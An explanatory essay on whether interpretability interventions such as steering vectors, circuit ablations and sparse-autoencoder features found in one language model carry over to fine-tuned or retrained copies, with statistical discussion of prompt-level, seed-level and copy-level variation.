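# Whether interventions found on averaged model behaviour carry over to retrained and fine-tuned copies

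## What is carried over, and between which copies

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers working on language models often change something inside the model while it runs and record how its behaviour shifts. They then conclude, usually from an average over many prompts, that the place they changed matters for that behaviour. People reuse the change in other copies of the model, most often one that has been fine-tuned (trained further on new data) and sometimes one retrained from scratch.

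Suppose a team wants Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to accept correction from its operators more readily. It follows the procedure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). For about 400 multiple-choice questions, the team records the model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), once with the accepting option and once with the resisting one. It subtracts the second record from the first and averages the differences to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at layer 13 makes the model lean more towards the accepting option. Another team then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and has to decide whether to trust the same vector on the new copy. The vector still has the right length, so the software will run without an error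 even if the vector has stopped working.

### What an intervention changes

A language model of the transformer type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it maintains one long vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it, so the residual stream after layer 13 is the running sum of everything the layers up to that point have written. Within a layer, several attention heads work side by side and move information between tokens. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of simple units called neurons and processes each token separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write a layer with input X as

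Y = X + Attention(X), then Z = Y + MLP(Y),

and the next layer receives Z. Steering adds one more term to a sum of this kind.

The vector in the example is a difference of means, v = mean(a₊) − mean(a₋), where a₊ and a₋ are the activations for the wanted and the unwanted answer. To steer, the team replaces an activation a with a + λv, where λ sets the strength. In ablation, a researcher can set a head's output to zero or remove a single direction from an activation. For a direction r of length one, the ablated activation is a − (a·r)r, which keeps everything in a except its projection onto r. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended at least in part on what the researcher removed. Researchers repeat such tests to try to isolate a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform one function.

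Researchers also often move LoRA corrections and sparse autoencoders between models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with relatively little compute. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to some of them, ΔW = BA, the product of two narrow matrices. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat the entries as candidate concepts and can amplify or suppress them one at a time.

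### Site, direction and strength

An intervention has a site (the layer, token position, head or neuron where it acts), a direction (the vector it adds or the component it removes) and a strength. Any of these can carry over to a new copy without the others.

Applying an intervention even slightly away from the right layer can make it much less effective. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. At most layers the vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14% to between 35% and 40%. At layers 23 and 24 it reached only about 21%, which they attribute to a normalisation step at the entrance to layer 25. A vector that works at one layer also doesn't show which vector will work at another. When they applied a vector early in the network, the change it produced at later layers was almost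 perpendicular to the vectors trained there, even though vectors at many layers improved accuracy by similar amounts.

Fine-tuning can rotate a direction even when the site stays fixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) defines a model's safety direction as its mean activation on unsafe prompts minus its mean activation on safe ones. It measures rotation as the angle between the base model's direction and its successor's, at the same layer and on the same prompts. As the title indicates, a probe (a classifier that reads activations without changing them) can still work after some rotation. This does not establish that an added vector would also work, because its effect depends on how later layers respond to it.

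In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a refusal direction had to be added in eleven chat models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction in each model as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, then looked for the smallest of five strengths at which adding it made the model refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. Although they expressed strength as a multiple of the typical size of each model's own activations, the strength needed still ranged from 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The site was halfway up the layers in ten models, but in Qwen2.5-72B the direction worked only three quarters of the way up. Eleven models from five families will presumably differ more than copies of one model do. But Armstrong and colleagues also set site and strength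 separately for every target in the paper's transfer tests, so those results show how well the direction carries over but not whether the site and strength do.

### Three relations between copies

A copy here means one set of trained weights. The source is the copy in which researchers found an intervention, and the target is the copy to which they apply it.

The closest relation is between a base model and its own fine-tuned version, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base are less closely related. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B both descend from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and an intervention carried from one to the other has to work despite both sets of changes. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights, so models trained from scratch with different seeds share an architecture and a training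 set but no starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses copies of this last kind, with nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a series of small research models. Rerunning a fine-tuning job with a new seed produces another fine-tuned version of the same base, since both runs begin from the same base weights.

Shared starting weights matter because the numbering of a network's internal coordinates is arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the example of two models that compute exactly the same function, where coordinate 17 of the residual stream in one is minus coordinate 203 in the other. A positive push on coordinate 17 in the first model has to become a negative push on coordinate 203 in the second. Sweeney relabelled seven transformers at random in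 the ways their architectures allow, and their output scores changed by little more than 0.0001. In the design that Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, a residual stream of d coordinates has 2^d × d! equally good labellings.

Training from random weights settles on one labelling of a model's coordinates by chance. Fine-tuning starts from the labelling it inherits, and nothing in the training objective rewards switching to another. When Sweeney matched coordinates between models by their activations, 96.2% to 100% kept the same position between models with the same base. The test could also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate, its nearest sibling on 91.5%, and Qwen2-1.5B, from a separate pretraining run, on 0.2%. The same-base pairs had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Matching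 coordinates are a precondition for an intervention to carry over, but they don't guarantee it, because fine-tuning can leave every coordinate in place and still change what the later layers do with it.

The order of attention heads is also arbitrary, in a simpler way. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes the output of an attention layer as a sum with one term per head, so reordering the heads doesn't change the output. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, had used the corresponding fact about hidden neurons to line up separately trained networks. The head number in "layer 3, head 1" therefore identifies the same head only within one family of descendants, not in a model trained from another seed. The layer number is not arbitrary in this way, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*,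 and earlier layers may well track more superficial relations between words than later ones.

Within a family, attention heads generally keep the same numbers after further training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the attention weights of base models with those of their further-trained versions and finds a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000, where 1 means the same direction. Shuffling the heads of one version lowers the similarity to between 0.07 and 0.15, even though the shuffled model computes the same function. The check covered one block in each of three models.

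### Averages over prompts and averages over copies

The steering vector in the customer-service case is an average over prompts within a single set of weights. This average hides differences between inputs, which can be large. For several of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Using more prompts would make the average more precise for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it wouldn't show how much the fine-tuned version differs from that model.

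Averaging over copies means obtaining a result in each of several models and merging the results. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) extracts a direction from each source model, expresses the directions in a common coordinate system, averages them into a canonical direction, and reconstructs that direction in a model that was not part of the average. Raw vectors from independently trained models can't be meaningfully averaged, because coordinate 17 in one model is unrelated to coordinate 17 in another. A rule of thumb such as "steer halfway up the stack" is also an average over copies, but of sites rather than directions. It avoids this problem because relative depth means much the same thing in every model.

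Averaging over copies smooths out whatever is peculiar to each one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a study which averages over seeds implicitly treats seed-specific detail as noise. This may be sensible for someone looking for a general law, but the team with the customer-service model has one copy to steer and needs to know the details of that copy.

### Recovery

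To measure how well an intervention carries over, researchers compare it with the best available alternative, an intervention derived in the target itself. The first is the carried intervention and the second the native one. Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0),

where E is the behaviour they measure, for instance the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and E_0 is its value in the unmodified target. If the unmodified target refuses 5% of the prompts, its native vector raises this to 85% and the carried vector to 45%, then R = (45 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 0.5.

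An R of 1 means that the carried intervention works as well as the native one, and an R of 0 means that it has no effect, though values can fall outside that range. Sinii and colleagues used the same scale for steering vectors that they trained by reinforcement learning, rather than computing them as differences of means, and swapped among related models. Their results varied even between models that share a base. Vectors from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model had an R of 0.94 in its Instruct version. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an R of −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which means that model did worse with them than with no vector.

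The ratio is unreliable when the native effect is small. With a native effect of 2 percentage points, an error of one point in measuring the carried effect changes R by 0.5. Because some native probes performed close to chance, Armstrong and colleagues reported plain accuracies for their sentiment probe. A carried vector can also reach an R of 1 while having little effect, if the native vector barely works in the target. Computing R also requires building the native intervention, which is the work that carrying one over was supposed to save. The "relative steerability" of Tan and colleagues is a similar ratio, computed within a single model. It divides the effect of a vector from one prompt setting by the effect of a vector derived in the setting under test.

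### When two mechanisms count as the same

Recovery compares effects. It does not establish that source and target produce the behaviour in the same way, and researchers who want to predict transfer before testing it need some account of what "the same way" means. Trott starts from a distinction in psychology between idiographic claims, which describe a single case, and nomothetic claims, which are meant to hold generally. "Head 1 in layer 3 of this model attends to the previous token" is idiographic, and a list of head numbers is all it needs. A claim about language models at large has to specify what recurs from one to the next. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

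- **Function:** they do the same job, wherever they sit.
- **Position:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they emerge at the same point in training, for instance after the model has seen 2 billion tokens.
- **Relation:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations.

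Induction heads do well on most of these. An induction head detects that the current token has appeared before and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. These heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training, and they work together with another head that attends to the previous token. Not every mechanism will match this closely across models. In Pythia, Trott found that the point in training when a type of head appears was much more consistent across seeds than its location in the model.

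Matching function is the minimum in Trott's scheme, but most interventions need more. Reusing a steering vector unchanged requires the copies to match in position and also in configuration, because the same direction must have the same effect in both. Switching off a head by its number requires position to match down to the index, which only descendants of the same base share. A pooled recipe that fixes the relative depth and has the user derive a new vector in the target needs only matching function and rough position. An intervention can therefore fail to carry over even when both copies contain the same circuit by any reasonable functional test.

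In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space that responds to some property of the input. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image-recognition networks and suspected that the hypothesis was true, but they called their evidence anecdotal. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later reported that, in language models, the algorithms it studied and the types of components involved tend to recur across model sizes, while the size of the circuits can fluctuate considerably during training. This supports universality of function, but it offers little help to someone who wants to reuse a particular head number or vector in an independently trained model.

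If the universality hypothesis were mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed for a middle case in which some lessons transfer and others must be learned afresh for each model. Universality matters less for fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned model can resemble its base simply because it started from the base's weights, so an intervention could carry over within a family even if every new pretraining run produced different circuits. A model retrained from another seed has no such shared starting point. Carrying an intervention over to it depends on universality or on a learned map between the two models' coordinates, and such a map presupposes that the models represent similar things.

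## Finding an intervention in one model and measuring how uncertain it is

If the steering vector from Llama-2-7B-Chat does little in the customer-service copy, fine-tuning may be the cause. But the vector may also have been unreliable from the start, in which case repeating the search in the original model with different questions would have produced another layer or a weaker vector. Only measurements in the original model can distinguish these explanations, so they should come before any transfer.

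### The usual procedure and where it averages

Tan and colleagues split each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using 40% to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test. They randomised which letter marked the wanted answer, because if it were always "A", the vector might encode little besides the letter.

To choose a layer, they tried every layer on the 10% validation share. The best one was much the same for many behaviours, so they fixed it at layer 13 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a larger chat model from Alibaba. They then applied the vector at seven strengths λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded

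m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(unwanted answer),

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token. They averaged m over prompts at each strength and fitted a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of that line is the vector's steerability. A steep positive slope means that the vector works, and a negative one means that it pushes the model the wrong way.

A team that wants to use the vector has to choose one strength, and it should do so using prompts that it leaves out of the final test. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tried strengths from −4 to 2 and reported the one with the largest effect among those that kept the text fluent, apparently using the same 100 prompts to choose the strength and calculate the final figures. An effect selected this way will tend to be smaller on new prompts. If the team first uses new prompts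 when it tests the fine-tuned copy, it could mistake this drop for a failure of transfer.

The vector is therefore one of several averages in the procedure. The layer is chosen for having the best mean on validation prompts, and the slope describes the mean response to each strength.

### Prompts that respond weakly or in reverse

Tan and colleagues also fitted a separate line to each prompt. For the corrigibility questions in the running example, the slopes cluster around a high median but vary widely. For other behaviours, the slopes split into two clusters, one of which is negative in some cases.

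A confidence interval around the mean slope does not reveal whether a vector has opposite effects on different prompts. In an invented test set of 500 prompts, half have a slope of +2 and half have a slope of −1, so the mean slope is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.63. That interval is well above zero, which suggests the vector works, but it pushes half of the prompts in the wrong direction. If users of a fine-tuned copy send a larger share of prompts with negative slopes, the mean will fall even if fine-tuning changed nothing relevant in the weights.

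Some of the spread comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training data, but the vector still moved the model more easily when the wanted answer carried a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No" (or the reverse). The favoured letter was B for corrigibility and A for a set of questions on self-awareness. These biases explain a large part of the variance between prompts for some behaviours, while for others most of it remains unexplained. Resampling won't reveal the biases, because every resample contains the same format.

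Those results date from 2024, and later work has mostly tried to make the intervention depend on the prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) mentions conditional activation steering, which adds the vector only to prompts whose activations meet a condition, and Learn to Steer, which trains a small network to produce a new vector for each prompt. Such methods may help with the weak and reversed responses, but the condition or the small network also has to work on the target's activations.

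### The best layer differs from prompt to prompt

Gadgil and colleagues made the layer depend on the prompt as well. Using 13 of the same question sets and the same two models, they applied a mean-difference vector at every layer for each prompt and noted where the slope was steepest. On average, this layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed choice in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). The best layers for individual prompts ranged from early to late. This is compatible with the consistency that Tan and colleagues saw, because a mean over hundreds of prompts can peak at the same layer for many behaviours even when the best layer differs from prompt to prompt.

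One possible reason is that a behaviour depends on different concepts in different contexts. For example, a positive film review may depend on concepts related to acting and a positive restaurant review on concepts related to flavour, and a model may represent these at different depths.

Steering each prompt at its own best layer raised steerability by 55% on average in the Llama model and by 86% in the Qwen model. These figures are upper limits, because Gadgil and colleagues found each prompt's layer by trying all of them on that very prompt, and the best of 32 layers can never do worse than any single one. In practice someone has to predict the layer, so they trained a small network to do this from an embedding of the prompt (a vector summarising its content). They report that it consistently beat the fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in training. These results cover only multiple-choice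 questions and one behaviour at a time.

The fixed layer is therefore a compromise for one mix of prompts. A team that switches to a fine-tuned copy and new prompts at the same time can't tell whether the weights or the prompts caused a shift in the best layer. Running the old prompts through the new copy first avoids this problem.

### Resampling the prompts behind a circuit

Circuits raise a similar question about which components belong to them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the edges of circuits, meaning connections such as the one from an attention head to a later MLP. The importance of an edge e on a prompt x is

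S(e, x) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)),

where Y is the measured output, M(x) is what normally passes along the edge, and M(x′) is what would pass along it on an altered prompt x′. A discovery method averages these scores over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for this work, has 32,491 edges. Computing exact scores takes two runs per edge, or about 65,000 runs per prompt, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients instead. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact scores for this model and found that an edge's score typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. With a common gradient-based estimate, the variation often exceeded the mean.

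They then bootstrapped the whole procedure. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the analysis on each set. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean overlap over eight combinations of model and task was 0.561.

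| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence with two names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a criterion that only one of the eight combinations meets.

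The low values for the Llama models need careful interpretation. Across different settings of the method, the circuits for the two-name task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an overlap of just 0.75. Many of the Llama circuits also reproduced the model poorly. On verb agreement, their output differed from the full model's on 75% to 80% of prompts, so some of the instability may come from circuits that never captured the behaviour.

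Méloux and colleagues found higher overlap, about 0.8, when they used newly generated or paraphrased prompts instead of a bootstrap. A bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the distinct prompts on average, which may explain part of the difference. The method's settings can affect the result more than the prompts do. In one comparison of settings on the same data, a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.086.

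Some edges, however, recurred even when the settings varied. Across 330 circuits found for the year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and a handful of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A team that wants to switch off components in another copy would do better to start with that handful than with the list from a single run.

These figures also give a baseline for comparing copies of a model. If circuits found in one model on resampled prompts have an overlap of 0.39, the same overlap between the circuits of a base model and its fine-tuned version is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

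### Why a direction can be more stable than a list of components

Saadatinia and colleagues measured both kinds of stability in one experiment. Their method builds a circuit from sparse-autoencoder features at several layers. It links two features at successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and point in roughly compatible directions, then keeps the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour. It averages the directions of the linked features at each layer into a steering vector.

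They repeated this with two random draws of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The links overlapped between the two draws by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks). The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and the effect on behaviour hardly changed.

Slightly different prompts can change a list of edges more than an averaged vector, partly because a list requires a cut-off. If a method keeps edges that score above 0.100, it includes an edge at 0.101 and excludes one at 0.099, and a small change in the prompts can swap them. An average has no cut-off, so a small change in the data produces a small change in the vector.

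Saadatinia and colleagues explain their result by averaging, but averaging alone isn't enough. Suppose two vectors are each the mean of n feature directions of length one, k of which they share, and any two different features have a cosine of c. Then

cos(v₁, v₂) = (k + (n² − k)c) / (n + n(n − 1)c).

If two lists of 10 features share 7 (n = 10, k = 7), their Jaccard overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. The cosine between their averages is 0.70 if the features are unrelated (c = 0) and 0.94 if different features have a cosine of c = 0.3 with each other. Swapping one feature for another changes the average little when both point in similar directions. By the same rough calculation, the features shared between the two draws would account for the cosine of 0.90 on toxicity. On sycophancy they would give only about 0.77, so the swapped features there probably resembled each other.

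Difference-of-means vectors benefit from averaging in a similar way. Suppose each prompt contributes the same underlying direction plus independent noise, and the noise has ten times the squared length of the signal. The differences from two single prompts would then have an expected cosine of about 0.09, while two averages over 200 prompts each would have a cosine of about 0.95. A vector can therefore be highly reproducible even though hardly any single prompt's difference resembles it, which is how a stable direction can have unreliable effects on individual prompts.

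The evidence for stability in *CircuitSteer* comes from two draws in one model with 2 billion parameters, and the stability depends on what the researcher varies. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the sycophancy prompts and replaced only the contrasting ones, the new vector's cosine with the original fell to 0.45 for another sample from the same domain and to about 0.35 or less for unrelated web text. The vector made with web text had no effect. The toxicity vector was more stable, with a cosine of at least 0.60 and some effect in every case. A direction is safer to carry over than a list of components only if the team also knows that it stays similar when the contrasting prompts change.

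### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep only the stable part of a circuit. The method deletes each prompt (or image) from the data with a fixed probability p, runs an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs and rejects those that are absent from more than that share. It makes no decision on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

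Anani and colleagues prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the decisions it does make would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the data, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers only one edit (r = 1). To cover many edits, the method has to delete nearly all the prompts. The experiment on the year task in GPT-2 small used p = 0.99 with 100 prompts, so each run kept one prompt on average, and the guarantee covered 50 edits.

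The resulting circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones on all three language tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On a harder version of the two-name task with added distractions, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Smaller circuits with the same accuracy suggest that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. But the language tests covered only GPT-2 small, and a component that looks important on every prompt for the same spurious reason would also be certified.

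Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds. These are analysis seeds, which fix the interpretability method's random choices, here which prompts it deletes, while the model's weights stay the same. Neither this result nor the guarantee covers a model trained from another seed, where even the numbering of the components changes.

### Variation from sparse autoencoders

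A sparse autoencoder is a trained network, so it also depends on a random seed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features change with the seed but the space they span does not. Two pairs of axes can describe the same plane even if none of their axes match.

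An intervention that amplifies one dictionary entry therefore depends on the choice of dictionary. A team that trains a new autoencoder for its fine-tuned copy may find no counterpart to the old entry, even if the model has barely changed. A direction built from several entries is more likely to reappear. Using the old dictionary on both copies removes this source of variation, as long as it still reconstructs the new copy's activations well.

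Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about single features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that larger dictionaries recover more of the features most common in the training text. If so, the common features should recur from one dictionary to the next. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

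These results don't contradict the 30% figure, since Peng and colleagues varied dictionary size and training text, and they accept that changing the seed alone alters the features. They didn't test whether the recurring features are useful for steering. Still, a feature that appears in several dictionaries seems a better candidate for transfer than one found only once.

Hardware can also add variation. Chen and colleagues built graphs of the dictionary features that are active together in Qwen3-1.7B. Rebuilding a graph on the same type of graphics processor reproduced it exactly, but using a different type changed it about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning with a new seed. They withdrew an earlier conclusion about the effect of longer training because the pattern behind it was no larger than this difference.

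### What to record before a transfer

For the corrigibility vector, the team should first resample its 400 or so training questions at least 100 times, compute a vector from each sample, and apply all the vectors to the same test questions. This gives an interval for the mean slope and a range of cosines between the vectors. Resampling only the test questions would miss the uncertainty in the vector itself. The team should also compute and record a few vectors from newly written contrasting prompts, since the *CircuitSteer* results suggest that the choice of prompts can matter more than which questions are sampled.

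The team should also save the slope for every test question, along with the letter that marked the wanted answer. It can then run the same questions through the fine-tuned copy and compare the slopes question by question. If the intervention has the reverse effect on a fifth of the questions in both models, and they are mostly the same questions, fine-tuning did not cause the reversals.

Finally, it needs the mean slope at every layer, with an interval, and the share of questions for which each layer is best. If the vector fails at layer 13 of the copy, the team can derive a new vector at each layer of the copy, repeat the sweep, and compare the two profiles. A profile with a similar shape but a peak at layer 15 suggests that the site has shifted. If the peak is still at layer 13, it is more likely that the direction has changed.

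## Pooling results across copies and what the average leaves out

Sweeping every layer of every new copy is slow, so a team may prefer to start from a rule derived from several models, such as "steer at mid-depth". How useful the rule is in the customer-service copy depends on how much those models differed, which the rule alone doesn't show.

### From several models to one rule

To derive such a rule, a researcher builds the intervention separately in each model, applies it at each layer and records the effect. If the models have different numbers of layers, the researcher divides each layer number by the model's total, so that layer 14 of 28 and layer 16 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Plain layer numbers are enough for copies of one model. The researcher can then average the effects at each depth and choose the depth with the highest average, or find the best depth in each model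 and average those depths, which can give a different answer.

Anyone who applies the rule to another model assumes that it comes from the same population as the models that were averaged. Trott points out that the field has no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be. Ten copies that differ only in their training seed are good evidence about an eleventh, but weaker evidence about a copy that has also been fine-tuned on thousands of customer-service conversations.

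### An invented example with ten copies

Suppose that a researcher tests an intervention in ten copies of a model and that it works at only one of two layers in each. The numbers are made up:

| | Effect at layer 10 | Effect at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies | 0.8 | 0 |
| Four copies | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all ten | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The pooled profile peaks at layer 10, which suggests intervening there. This has no effect in four of the ten copies, whose best layer is 14. Averaging the best layers is even worse, because it gives (6 × 10 + 4 × 14)/10 = 11.6, and intervening at layer 11 or 12 doesn't work in any copy.

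The mean effect at layer 10 is 0.48, and the spread between copies, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.41. The usual 95% interval for the mean is

0.48 ± 2.26 × 0.41/√10, or about 0.18 to 0.78.

This interval excludes zero, so a paper could correctly report that the intervention works at layer 10 on average. But like an interval for a mean over prompts, it doesn't show how individual cases differ. With 1,000 copies in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.46 to 0.50, and 400 of them would still gain nothing.

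Someone with an eleventh copy needs a prediction for that copy. The standard formula adds the spread between copies to the uncertainty about the mean:

0.48 ± 2.26 × 0.41 × √(1 + 1/10), or about −0.50 to 1.46.

That range reflects how little the average reveals, but most of the values in it never occur. A better prediction is a 60% chance of an effect of 0.8 and a 40% chance of none, though with only ten copies the 60% is very uncertain. The data don't even establish that layer 10 is better on average, since the mean difference between the two layers is 0.16, with an interval of −0.43 to 0.75.

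The example is extreme because the intervention fails completely at the wrong layer. If the effect fell by only 0.05 for each layer away from the best one, the effect at layer 12 would be 0.7 in every copy, and the average best layer would be a sensible choice. The average best layer is therefore safest when the intervention works over a broad range of layers in each copy.

### A separate effect for each copy

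Statisticians often handle data of this kind with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall effect and lets each copy depart from it. For prompt i in copy j, the measured effect is

y_ij = μ + u_j + ε_ij.

Here μ is the mean over copies, u_j is copy j's departure from the mean, and ε_ij is the remaining variation between prompts, some of which may respond weakly or in reverse, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. The standard version assumes that the u_j follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ and the ε_ij one with standard deviation σ. (If every copy answers the same prompts, the model also needs a term for each prompt.) With J copies and n prompts per copy,

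variance of the estimated mean = τ²/J + σ²/(Jn),

variance of the prediction for a new copy = τ² + τ²/J + σ²/(Jn).

Adding prompts reduces only the last term, while adding copies reduces every term except the first τ² in the prediction, which is the real difference between copies. A researcher who treats 500 prompts in each of ten copies as 5,000 independent measurements will greatly overstate the precision. In the invented example, if prompts within a copy all responded alike, this mistake would give an interval for the mean of 0.47 to 0.49 instead of 0.18 to 0.78.

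The model also gives an estimate for each copy, which lies between that copy's own average and the overall mean. The weight on the copy's own average is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

With σ = 1 and 100 prompts, w is 0.2 if the copies barely differ (τ = 0.05) and 0.94 if they differ a lot (τ = 0.4). When the copies are alike, the estimate for each copy therefore depends heavily on the results from the others.

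The normality assumption fails when the copies form two groups. A normal distribution fitted to the ten copies at layer 10, with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.41, puts more than a third of copies between 0.28 and 0.68, where there are none, and about one in eight below zero. A mixture model suits these data better because it separately estimates the probability that a copy responds and the size of the effect in those that do.

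Plotting one point per copy is usually enough to notice such groups, provided each point is precise. Rahman (2025), in *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals*, reanalysed the reaction times of ten people who had each completed 4,000 trials of a visual search task. Six showed little or no effect of either experimental condition. The other four responded at clearly different speeds depending on whether the target was present. A group mean would have shown a moderate effect typical of neither group. But Rahman identified the groups by inspecting the curves, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of judgement.

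### Averages of working neurons that don't work

Neuroscientists ran into this problem well before anyone steered a language model. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes a simulation that Golowasch and colleagues published in 2002. They generated 2,000 model neurons with different ion channel strengths and selected 164 that each fired a single spike followed by a sustained plateau. When they built a neuron with the average channel strengths of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

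The average failed because the working settings formed a curved region and their average fell outside it. For example, if a neuron works only when the product of two settings is close to 1, then (0.25, 4) and (4, 0.25) both work, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5 and doesn't. The same could happen when researchers average the layer and the strength of an intervention separately across copies. If some copies need a weak push early in the network and others need a strong push late, the averaged setting may suit none of them.

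Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how widely working settings can vary in a small circuit. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron network that produces a rhythm in the lobster's stomach, trying five or six strengths for each of seven connections. To count as realistic, a version had to match recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, and 452,516 versions (2.2%) did. Among these, six of the seven connections took every strength tried, from zero to the maximum. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations could show that real circuits vary so much. Even if real circuits vary less than the simulations suggest, averaging can fail wherever very different settings produce the same behaviour. Marder also stresses that means often describe individuals well, so these cases show that averaging can fail but give little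 evidence of how often it does.

### Two-peaked outcomes across training seeds

Language models that differ only in their random seed can split into groups with different accuracy. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy.

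Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated new seeds for them. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing, or better. With 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above.

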